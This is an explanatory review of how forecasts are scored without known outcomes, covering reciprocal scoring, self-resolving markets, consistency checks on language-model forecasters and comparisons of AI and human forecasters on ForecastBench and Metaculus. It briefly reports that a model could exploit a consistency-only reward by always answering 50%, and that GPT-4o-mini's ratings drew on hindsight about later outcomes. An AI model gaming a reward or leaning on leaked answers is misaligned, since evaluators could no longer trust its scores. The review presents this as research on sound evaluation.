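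They illustrate the reasoning with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. All three could say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Each is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one of the three always does the serious modeling, and everyone expects serious modeling to lead to the same number, then 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

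The last assumption is strong, because people who work hard may find different evidence. The paper's formal model avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters have no shared starting estimate. But suppose everyone starts from 100 million deaths and then sees one private clue, which deserves as much weight as the starting estimate. Anna's clue points to 140 million, so her honest estimate is 120 million. She expects the others' clues to average 120 million too, so she expects their honest estimates to average 110 million. To match them, she should answer 110 million. The others reason the same way, so she should go lower still, and this continues until everyone ignores their clue and answers 100 million. If they all care as much about being right as about matching the others, Anna ends up at about 113 million.

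As a remedy, Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information internally. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a clue, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. To discourage laziness and collusion, they suggest requiring visible contributions to team discussions and keeping team membership anonymous.

### Comparison with payment on real outcomes

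In their main experiment, online participants forecast ten quantities that would become known on June 30, 2021, such as new Covid cases in India and the value of the S&P 500. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups, with 1,284 people in total after exclusions. One group competed for prizes by trying to match the outcomes. Another competed by trying to match the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records in an earlier tournament. In the control group, a random draw decided the prizes. The errors below are in standard deviations, relative to the control group's average, and lower is better.

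| Group | Median error, central forecast | Median error, five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random prizes | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

For central forecasts, rewarding people for matching superforecasters worked about as well as rewarding them for matching outcomes (p = 0.40), and both beat random prizes. The experiment is not precise enough to establish that the two incentives are equally effective. Judged by averages instead of medians, matching superforecasters produced two thirds of the gain that matching outcomes did, with an uncertainty range from all of that gain to none of it.

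The group paid for matching outcomes did better on the five percentiles (p = 0.03), but this measure is flawed. It adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome, so a forecaster would do best by giving the same number five times.

The superforecasters in the study were competing for prizes based on the outcomes. The experiment therefore shows that people can predict the forecasts of a panel rewarded for accuracy, but it does not show what happens when neither group will ever be scored against an outcome.

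Karger and colleagues came closer to that situation in the summer of 2020, when two teams of about a dozen forecasters estimated how 13 policies would affect US Covid deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Their forecasts of deaths without any new policy can be checked against the actual numbers. The pooled median was 280,000 for 2020, when about 379,000 people died, and about 110,000 for 2021, when 317,000 had died by late September. In a survey afterward, 12 of 19 participants said they had always stated their exact beliefs.

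### The 2022 tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for forecasts of threats to humanity's survival, where feedback is slow and the stakes are extreme. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament applied it that year with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. On distant questions, participants gave their own forecasts and predicted what other participants would forecast. The organizers could score the predictions about other participants without waiting for the outcome.

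The tournament also included shorter-term questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews the first 38 questions to resolve, out of the tournament's 172. In the next table, percentages are the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcome, and the other figures are median forecasts.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
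| AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | July 2025 |
| AI score on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% | |
| AI score on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark | 7.2% | 25% | |
| AI score on QuALITY, a reading benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% | |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, 2024 (million tonnes) | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

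Both groups expected AI to progress too slowly and climate technology to progress too fast. Reciprocal scoring would have hidden these errors. On hydrogen, the two medians were $1 apart, so each group would have had a squared error of 1 against the other. The squared errors against the actual cost were 9 and 16. A superforecaster who said $5.50 would have been closer to the truth than the rest of the group but would have had a squared error of 4 against the experts.

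Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than simply assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of all forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Accuracy on these questions was also almost uncorrelated with participants' views on long-term risks. Organizers of a reciprocal contest can still recruit people with good short-run records, but so far those records provide little evidence about whose views of 2100 to trust.

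### Markets that resolve themselves

In reciprocal scoring, neither team sees the other's forecasts. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, instead propose a market in which everyone sees all earlier reports:

1. Traders arrive one at a time. Each one states a probability, which becomes the new market price.
2. After each report, the market ends with a small fixed probability.
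3. The final report, r, replaces the outcome. A trader who moved the price from p to q earns r log(q/p) + (1 − r) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).
4. The last k traders receive a flat fee instead.

A trader who moves the price from 50% to 60% earns 0.061 if the final report is 70% and loses 0.061 if it is 40%. The final trader knows everything the earlier reports revealed. If all traders are honest, each expects the final report, on average, to equal their current belief (the martingale property), so stating that belief earns the most on average.

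However, a trader who can influence the final report has a reason to exaggerate. Moving the price from 50% to 90% earns 0.37 if the final report is also 90%, while moving it to 70% earns only 0.08 if the final report is also 70%. Hiding the trader's report would bring back Anna's problem, because the trader would hedge toward the shared starting estimate.

The flat fee solves this by ensuring that at least k reports follow every report scored against the final one. The independent evidence in these later reports dilutes the influence of a false report. If each trader has a yes-or-no hint that is right 70% of the time, the paper's formula requires six later reports. For an average of 20 traders to be paid according to the final report, the market should then have a 1/26 chance of ending after each report. Each trader has a 21% chance of receiving the flat fee, and cannot know beforehand whether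 they will get it.

Under these rules truth is an equilibrium, so nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest. The proof assumes that

- traders are rational and indifferent to risk, and know this about each other;
- they all start from the same prior beliefs, and know this too;
- different evidence leads to different forecasts, so later traders can work out what evidence lay behind a report;
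- given the true answer, each trader's evidence is independent of the others';
- every trader has some minimum amount of evidence, and nobody's is close to conclusive.

Other equilibria exist. If everyone repeats the starting price, they all earn zero, which is less than honest traders earn on average. But if everyone swaps yes and no, stating 30% when they believe 70%, they earn as much as they would by being honest, provided the market starts at 50%. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such equilibria less plausible and leave experiments to future work.

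*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) doubts that ordinary prediction markets would work if their own final prices decided the payments, since nothing outside the market would give the contracts a value. The review describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate. Its organizers settled the contracts at the final prices because the replications took too long. The prices correctly predicted the results of 75% of the replications, but this is not evidence for self-resolving markets because participants had expected to be paid based on the real results.

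### Putting a price on inconsistency

A sponsor can also check one forecaster's answers against each other. Suppose a language model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. If the model buys contracts that pay $1 at prices matching these probabilities, a bettor can sell it both for $1.10, pay out $1 whatever happens, and keep 10 cents. A set of bets with a guaranteed profit is called a Dutch book. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the stated probabilities violate the rules of probability.

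Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, price the misfit using the log score. The bettor replaces the model's forecasts with consistent ones and earns the improvement in the total log score. If the model gives a to the event and b to its negation, the largest gain the bettor can guarantee is

−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

If a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening, replacing these forecasts with about 45% and 55% improves their total log score by 0.010 whatever the outcome. For forecasts of 89% and 1%, whose sum is also ten points away from 100%, the improvement is 0.057, because the log score penalizes errors more heavily near 0% and 100%.

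Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to forecasters built from eight language models, then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions from forecasting platforms and from news articles. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Condition | Correlation, platforms | Correlation, news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
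| Paraphrase | Rewording A leaves P(A) unchanged | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The conditional check did very well, but the researchers learned this only after trying all ten. The combined score is a fairer guide, and it is only slightly better than MMLU, a general knowledge test on which error rates had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the same Brier scores. Much of the link may exist because better models are better at both tasks.

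Later studies found closer links between consistency and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probabilities of 14 related events concerning a share's return on the next day. In one case, GPT-OSS-120B gave 40.00% and 38.33% to two adjacent ranges of returns, but 81.67% to the two together instead of 78.33%, so a bettor could guarantee a profit of about 1.1% of the total stake. Averaged over all cases, the guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2% for this model to 20% for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but the rankings by guaranteed profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. Some of the models' training data may have covered the test period, which could have affected their accuracy.

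Consistency also depended on the prompt. Irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%, made GPT-OSS-120B less consistent. Asking about all 14 events in one prompt removed nearly all the inconsistency.

FutureSearch's *The best forecasters agree with themselves* looks for implausible combinations of forecasts as well as impossible ones. An agent might give an 8% chance that Russia will invade another European country besides Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts are mathematically consistent, but they imply that Austria would almost certainly be the target. A reviewing model corrects such forecasts, and FutureSearch measures inconsistency by the size of the corrections. Among nine agents tested on 1,430 questions, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.85 with accuracy. But what the reviewing model treats as plausible depends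 on its own estimates, so the measure also reflects how much an agent disagrees with another forecaster, which makes it partly reciprocal scoring.

### Training for consistency

If consistent forecasters are more accurate, making a forecaster more consistent might also make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini answer linked questions and then replacing its forecasts with consistent ones. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks they used for the correction, but not reliably on other checks, and they were not reliably more accurate.

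The arithmetic of the correction helps explain this. Changing the forecasts for an event and its negation from 50% and 60% to 45% and 55% improves the total log score over the two questions whether or not the event happens. But if it happens, 45% is a worse forecast than 50% on the original question, and the whole gain comes from the forecast for the negation. FutureSearch's broader corrections improved the Brier scores of all nine agents, by 0.0003 to 0.0031, though only four of the gains were statistically significant. Some of the improvement may have come from the reviewing model's knowledge.

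*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the guaranteed profit as a penalty in training, and Andrews and Sarkar suggest using it to reward a whole group of related forecasts at once. Neither paper trains a model this way. Andrews cites related work from 2025 and 2026. Lee and colleagues proposed extra rewards for consistency, and Kim and colleagues trained models to violate the martingale property less. Chandak and colleagues found that OpenForecaster became more consistent after training on outcomes alone, so consistency can be a by-product of learning to forecast.

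Consistency would be easy to exploit if it were the only reward. A model that always answers 50% passes seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, though it fails the conditional check. A model that is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. Paleka and colleagues suggest choosing the checks at random or having an adversary look for ones the model will fail. Andrews regards the penalty as a supplement to other rewards.

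*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) evaluates and trains language models by comparing their answers with those of other models, a method called peer prediction. Larger Llama models received higher scores across 85 subject areas, and the scores were positively correlated with accuracy by area. Such a correlation depends on the models not all making the same mistakes.

### When everyone has the same wrong base rate

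Forecasters can agree with each other, or with themselves, and still be wrong. Suppose a kind of disaster has a 20% chance of happening in any decade. Both teams in a reciprocal contest believe the chance is 5%, but one forecaster has worked out the correct figure. The same people also trade in a self-resolving market that starts and ends at 5%.

| Measure | Forecast of 5% | Forecast of 20% |
|---|---|---|
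| Squared distance from the other team (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0225 |
| Earnings in the self-resolving market (higher is better) | 0 | −0.094 |
| Guaranteed gain for a bettor, if the negation gets 95% or 80% (lower is better) | 0 | 0 |
| Expected Brier loss on the real outcome (lower is better) | 0.1825 | 0.16 |

Reciprocal scoring and the market penalize the only correct forecaster, and the consistency check cannot tell the two forecasts apart.

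Karger and colleagues respond to the worry about bias by arguing that forecasters with strong records have been well calibrated on many kinds of questions. This is reasonable for questions that resemble the ones in those records, but less convincing for distant risks, given the 2022 tournament's findings on short-run accuracy and the errors that both of its groups shared.

A self-resolving market can overcome the wrong base rate if traders have enough independent evidence about the particular event. A belief of 5% instead of 20% understates the odds by a factor of 4.75. Each hint that is right 70% of the time changes the odds by a factor of 7/3, so two extra hints pointing to a disaster outweigh the error. But such hints are scarce for events decades away. And if forecasters have all read the same few studies, their evidence is not independent, so the proof no longer applies.

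Forecasts can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. FutureSearch argues that this takes effort, because many forecasts that each look reasonable must all err in a coordinated way, but forecasts based on the same base rate can do so without effort. Someone who starts from a 5% chance of disaster per decade and treats the decades as independent will give a 40% chance of at least one disaster in a century, and these forecasts are consistent. A consistency check helps only if some of the forecasts come from another source. If the same person gives 89% for the century because of the historical record, the forecasts conflict, since ten chances of 5% cannot add up to more than 50%. The check still does not show which forecast to change.

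Outcomes can show whether 5% or 20% is the better forecast if the same kind of event also occurs on a shorter timescale. If the true rate is 20%, the outcomes of about 21 independent questions would, on average, favor 20% over 5% by 20 to 1. They would correct the long-range forecasts only if the short-range and long-range events have the same base rate. The next group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030.

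## Telling skill from luck when comparing forecasters

Even after the outcomes are known, it is difficult to tell whether the forecaster with the better score is more skilled or just luckier. Two public comparisons of people and machines, the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench benchmark and a series of tournaments on Metaculus, show this difficulty.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench uses dataset questions and market questions. A program generates the dataset questions by filling in templates from regularly updated records of armed conflict, economic statistics, share prices, temperatures and Wikipedia entries. One such question is whether a share will close higher on a certain date than on the day forecasts are due. Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Paleka and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language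 Model Forecasters* that 3,220 of the 6,402 questions in an early set came from a single database of conflicts. A good score on such a set may show mainly that a model can extend a few kinds of time series.

ForecastBench's dataset questions resolve on fixed dates. If a market question is still open, the benchmark scores the forecast against the current market price, so a forecast of 80% has a squared error of 0.01 when the price is 70%. A new entry appears on the main leaderboard after 50 days. A preliminary leaderboard ranks it once at least 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, usually after about ten days.

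Forecasters who enter at different times answer different questions, and some sets are harder than others. ForecastBench therefore estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's skill jointly from all the scores, and removes the part due to difficulty. Suppose superforecasters scored 0.10 in 2024 (lower is better) on questions where an old model scored 0.16, and in 2026 a new model scores 0.08 on questions where the old model scores 0.13. The new model has the better raw score, but the superforecasters beat the old model by 0.06 and the new model beats it by only 0.05, so the adjusted comparison puts the superforecasters ahead by 0.01. This assumes that the old model is equally weak on both sets. If nobody runs the old model anymore, the comparison has to pass through a chain of other models, and each link adds error.

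An earlier update, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported that superforecasters were still more accurate than every model. The best model, GPT-4.5, had a Brier score of 0.101. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for evidence and combines forecasts from several models. A test of whether it was as accurate as the superforecasters gave a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The p-values for two entries from xAI were 0.16 and 0.15, and the p-value for one from Google DeepMind was 0.14. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which no AI system had done before.

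Superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges that its extrapolation from their results becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. The objection is sound, though Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' forecasts. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. In the machines' favor, a reader of the institute's earlier update thought it unfair to compare one model's forecast with the median of a crowd, since taking a median removes much of the individual error. This matters less for a system like Cassi's, which combines several forecasts itself.

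### Professionals and bots on Metaculus

Metaculus reports two versions of the log score. If p is the probability a forecaster gave to what happened, then for a yes-or-no question

baseline score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

peer score = 100 × (ln p − average of ln p among the other forecasters).

Suppose three people forecast an event, and it happens.

| Forecast | Baseline score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|
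| 80% | 68 | 38 |
| 60% | 26 | −5 |
| 50% | 0 | −33 |

The baseline score depends partly on how predictable the question was. The peer score removes this dependence because everyone on the same question faces the same difficulty, and the peer scores on each question add up to zero. But a forecaster may get a high peer score only because the other forecasters were weak.

Metaculus compares people with machines by combining the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of ten leading bots into another. The bots' score is their peer score against the professionals alone. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the results for six seasons.

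| Season | Bots' score | Extra probability the professionals gave to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The last column is a geometric average calculated from the scores. An advantage of 22% means, for example, giving the actual outcome a probability of 61% instead of 50%.

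The summer result is a statistical tie (two-sided p = 0.935), but it does not show that the teams are equally good. A gap of 0.26 points with that p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a true lead of more than six points for the professionals or about six for the bots. Chance could explain the change from spring to summer (p = 0.784), but the improvement since 2025 is much too large for that.

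Individual results favor the professionals more. Four of the ten professionals beat all 274 bots, even though the best of 274 should have had more good luck than the best of ten.

In the Metaculus Cup, people and bots compete as individuals. De Neufville (2026), who works with the AI company Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that Preseen came third in the spring of 2026. On August 20, during the summer season, a bot led with 661 points, a human was second with 621, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. AI systems finished that season in the top two places, and an AI won the Cup for the first time, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

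Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) notes that a Cup season has only about fifty questions. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the gap between the two teams' scores had a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. If the gap between two equally skilled Cup entrants varies as much, the gap between their totals after 50 questions has a standard deviation of about 130 points. The bot's 40-point lead in August could therefore easily have come from luck. Several bots near the top are better evidence of skill than one bot's victory, though bots that use similar models may also get lucky on the same questions.

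In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concluded in November that AI systems now equal or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. It is still unclear how far this extends to other kinds of questions, such as conditional forecasts. For example, a forecaster might be asked how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. If the Democrats lose, nobody will observe the answer.

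### How many questions a comparison needs

To compare two forecasters who answered the same questions, subtract one Brier score from the other on each question. If the differences have a standard deviation of s, their average over n independent questions has a standard error of s/√n. A true difference of d equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for significance, when

n = (1.96 × s/d)².

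With s = 0.15 and d = 0.01, the formula gives about 860 questions. A study of that size has only a 50% chance of detecting the difference, because luck is as likely to push the measured value below the threshold as above it. For an 80% chance, the formula uses 2.8 instead of 1.96.

| True Brier difference | Questions for an even chance of detecting it | Questions for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
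| 0.05 | 35 | 71 |
| 0.02 | 216 | 442 |
| 0.01 | 864 | 1,766 |
| 0.005 | 3,457 | 7,064 |

Differences of 0.01 or 0.02 matter in practice. *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2024) calls 0.02 a large margin. It cites Good Judgment figures of 0.146 for the superforecasters' combined forecasts and 0.195 for those of all participants, a gap of about 0.05. A test with 100 questions can usually detect that gap, but not the much smaller ones between leading systems.

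Showing that two forecasters are equally good takes even more data. Suppose we count them as equally good when their scores differ by less than 0.01. If the true difference is zero, a study needs about 1,900 questions for an 80% chance of ruling out larger differences in both directions. A p-value of 0.14 or 0.41 shows only that the study did not find a difference.

The calculation also depends on both forecasters answering the same questions, because a hard question then worsens both their scores. If they answer different questions, and each one's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, it takes about 4,800 questions each to have an even chance of detecting a difference of 0.01. ForecastBench's difficulty adjustment recovers some, but not all, of the lost precision.

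Finally, the questions have to be independent. In September 2024, many questions about American policy in 2025 depended on who would win the presidential election. Paleka and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hidden fair coin. If it lands heads, every later toss has a two-thirds chance of heads, and if it lands tails, a one-third chance. An honest forecaster who cannot see the coin says 50% for each toss. One rival always says 67% and another always says 33%, as if they knew how the coin had landed. The honest forecaster has the best expected log score, −0.69 per toss against −0.75 for each rival. But one of the rivals will have guessed right, so after 100 tosses the honest forecaster finishes first only about 4% of the time.

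A rough correction is to divide the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions in each related group and ρ is the correlation between their score differences. If 860 questions fall into groups of 20 with a correlation of 0.2, they provide as much evidence as 179 independent ones. If one election links all 860 with a correlation of only 0.05, they are equivalent to about 20, and adding more questions about that election could not raise the total above 20. Paleka and colleagues recommend testing over several separate periods. The forecast dates must also differ between tests, so that each election is still undecided in only one of them.

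### When the answer leaks into the test

Later information can leak into tests on past events, just as it can into training on them. Paleka and colleagues found examples even when they limited a search engine by date. They searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the winner of the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, limiting results to pages from January to September of that year. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize, which was announced in October. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Removing pages that obviously contain later information does not fully solve the problem, because the original version of an updated article may have pointed to the wrong outcome. A forecaster tested without that article avoids a mistake it might have made at the time.

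A model's training data may also include events after its stated cutoff date. A version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and responded that it had no information on when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues wrote in its instructions that the cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a November meeting in advance. Testing only on events after the model's release date is safer, but it leaves fewer questions and less time for them to resolve.

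Cao, Jiang and Xu (2026), in *Seeing the Goal, Missing the Truth*, measured how much hindsight can improve results in a financial test. They gave GPT-4o-mini transcripts of calls in which S&P 500 companies discuss their earnings with investors, and asked it to rate how positive the business sentiment was. In half of the trials, they added one sentence to the prompt telling the model that the ratings would be used to predict monthly share returns. They then simulated buying shares in the top-rated fifth of companies and shorting the bottom-rated fifth.

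| Period | Monthly return, purpose not disclosed | Monthly return, purpose disclosed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model's cutoff of October 2023 | 1.069% | 1.552% | 0.483 points |
| After the cutoff | 2.239% | 2.269% | 0.030 points |

The extra sentence raised the return by 45% where the model could have learned about later events, and by almost nothing where it could not. The model's ratings apparently drew on what it had learned about how companies later fared. Asking it not to rely on later outcomes reduced the bias but did not remove it. An exchange about whether sentiment predicts returns, earlier in the same conversation, had nearly the same effect as the extra sentence.

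The leak shows up only in the difference between the two prompts. Comparing results before and after the cutoff would not have revealed it, since returns were higher after the cutoff with both prompts, perhaps because market conditions had changed. The difference between the prompts may understate the total effect of hindsight, because the model could have drawn on its memory even without the extra sentence. Tests of forecasting are particularly vulnerable to this leak, because a request for a forecast always reveals its purpose.

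Recent training can help a model forecast past events even if it does not know the outcomes. FutureSearch checked a sample of Claude Opus 5's searches in such a test and found no terms that had become relevant only after the forecast date. But it could not rule out that knowing the news of spring 2026 had made the model's research more targeted. The models in that test had training cutoffs from June 2025 to May 2026.

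### Copying the market

A model can also get a good score by copying somebody else's forecast. When ForecastBench scores an open question against the market price, a model that copies the price gets a nearly perfect score. Copying still works well on resolved questions because market prices are hard to beat.

Dominus (2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market prices they were given with the questions. The benchmark had tested 527 forecasters by August 11. Of those with enough resolved market questions for a comparison, 442 scored worse than they would have by submitting the price unchanged. None beat the price after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came close.

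A useful test of skill is whether mixing a forecast with the market price gives a more accurate forecast than the price alone. This is more useful than subtracting the market's Brier score from each forecaster's, which doesn't change the ranking when everyone answers the same questions. *AIA Forecaster* passed a test of this kind. But a company preprint, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), found almost no such benefit from leading models over 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Superforecasters added far more, though that result comes from a single round.

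Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the market price and measuring how much the model improves on that price. Metaculus instead hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes this precaution in its account of the spring season.

### Wrongly recorded outcomes

Unclear questions reduce the evidence, and in the spring of 2026 Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its bot tournament. Wrongly recorded outcomes do more harm because they can favor one forecaster over another. Suppose some events are practically certain to happen, but 2% of them are wrongly recorded as "no". Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who says 98% will then get a better average score than one who says 99.9%, even though 99.9% is closer to the truth.

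| Forecast | Average log score | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | −0.139 | 0.0200 |
| 98% | −0.098 | 0.0196 |

The first forecaster is closer to the truth but gets the worse score under both rules. The penalty is larger under the log score, where it is 0.041, about twice what a forecaster would lose on average by stating 60% for an event with a true chance of 70%. Paleka and colleagues calculate that if true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and 2% of outcomes are recorded wrongly, a forecaster gets the best average log score by never going below 3.8% or above 96.2%.

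The format of a question can also give bots an advantage unrelated to skill. Some questions have whole-number answers, such as how many aircraft Airbus will deliver in a month, but allow forecasts that include fractional values. A bot can put all its probability on whole numbers through the programming interface, while a person has to draw a smooth curve on the screen. Metaculus converts such questions to a different format when it discovers the problem.

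### Choosing the winner afterward

If all 527 ForecastBench entrants were exactly as accurate as the market, about 26 of them would still appear significantly better in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so an entrant needs a p-value below about 0.0001 to count as better than the market.

When many models are compared, the winner's margin tends to exaggerate its skill. Suppose 100 models, all exactly as good as a benchmark, each answer 300 questions, and the differences between their scores and the benchmark's are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 per question. On average, the best of them will appear to beat the benchmark by about 0.022, a difference that experienced forecasters call large. Real models make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect, but developers also try many prompts and settings that they never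 report, which increases it.

The remedy is to choose the winner on one set of questions and measure its accuracy on another. Metaculus did this in the spring, when it picked the ten bots for its team by their scores on questions the professionals did not answer. Which bots were on the team made a large difference in the summer, when a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, compared with −0.26 for the selected ten, as Wilson reports.

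When outcomes are delayed, the winner can also depend by chance on when the comparison is made. Questions resolve a few at a time, and ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night, so an observer can wait for a day when a favored model is ahead. If two forecasters are equally skilled, testing the accumulating results five times at the 5% level gives about a 14% chance of finding a significant difference at least once. Organizers can prevent this by fixing the comparison date before the first question resolves.

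### What an evaluation should report

Xu and colleagues cite an audit of 12 papers on benchmarks that found large gaps in what they disclosed. None of the eight papers about agents reported how much the agents cost to run. A careful evaluation of delayed forecasts should report at least the following:

1. **Dates.** When the system made each forecast, when its developer released the model, and how it scored on questions that resolved after the release. The evaluators should also state how many questions are still open, and include only those whose deadlines have passed.
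2. **Evidence.** What the system could search, and what a hand check of its searches and sources found. A simple classifier that sees only the questions' wording provides a further check. Paleka and colleagues found that one got 55% right on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold, where guessing would get 50%.
3. **Reference forecasts.** Scores on the same questions for the market price at the time of the forecast, for a constant forecast at a base rate known beforehand, and for any human forecasters.
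4. **Uncertainty.** The average paired difference and its interval, calculated with related questions grouped together, and the number of groups.
5. **Selection.** How many models, prompts and settings the developers tried, and whether they chose the final one on separate questions.
6. **Outcomes.** How many questions the evaluators annulled, how often a hand check found a wrong outcome, and whether the ranking changes without the disputed questions.
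7. **Scores by type of question.** The Brier score, the log score and calibration, separately by topic and by the time between forecast and outcome.

An average score over all questions can hide a forecaster's skill on some of them. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, half of the questions have a 50% base rate and half have a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but gives only the base rate on the other questions has a Brier score of 0.125. One who gives only the base rate for the rare events, but lowers the score on the other questions from 0.25 to 0.15, gets 0.099. The second forecaster ranks higher, but someone who needs warnings of rare events should choose the first.
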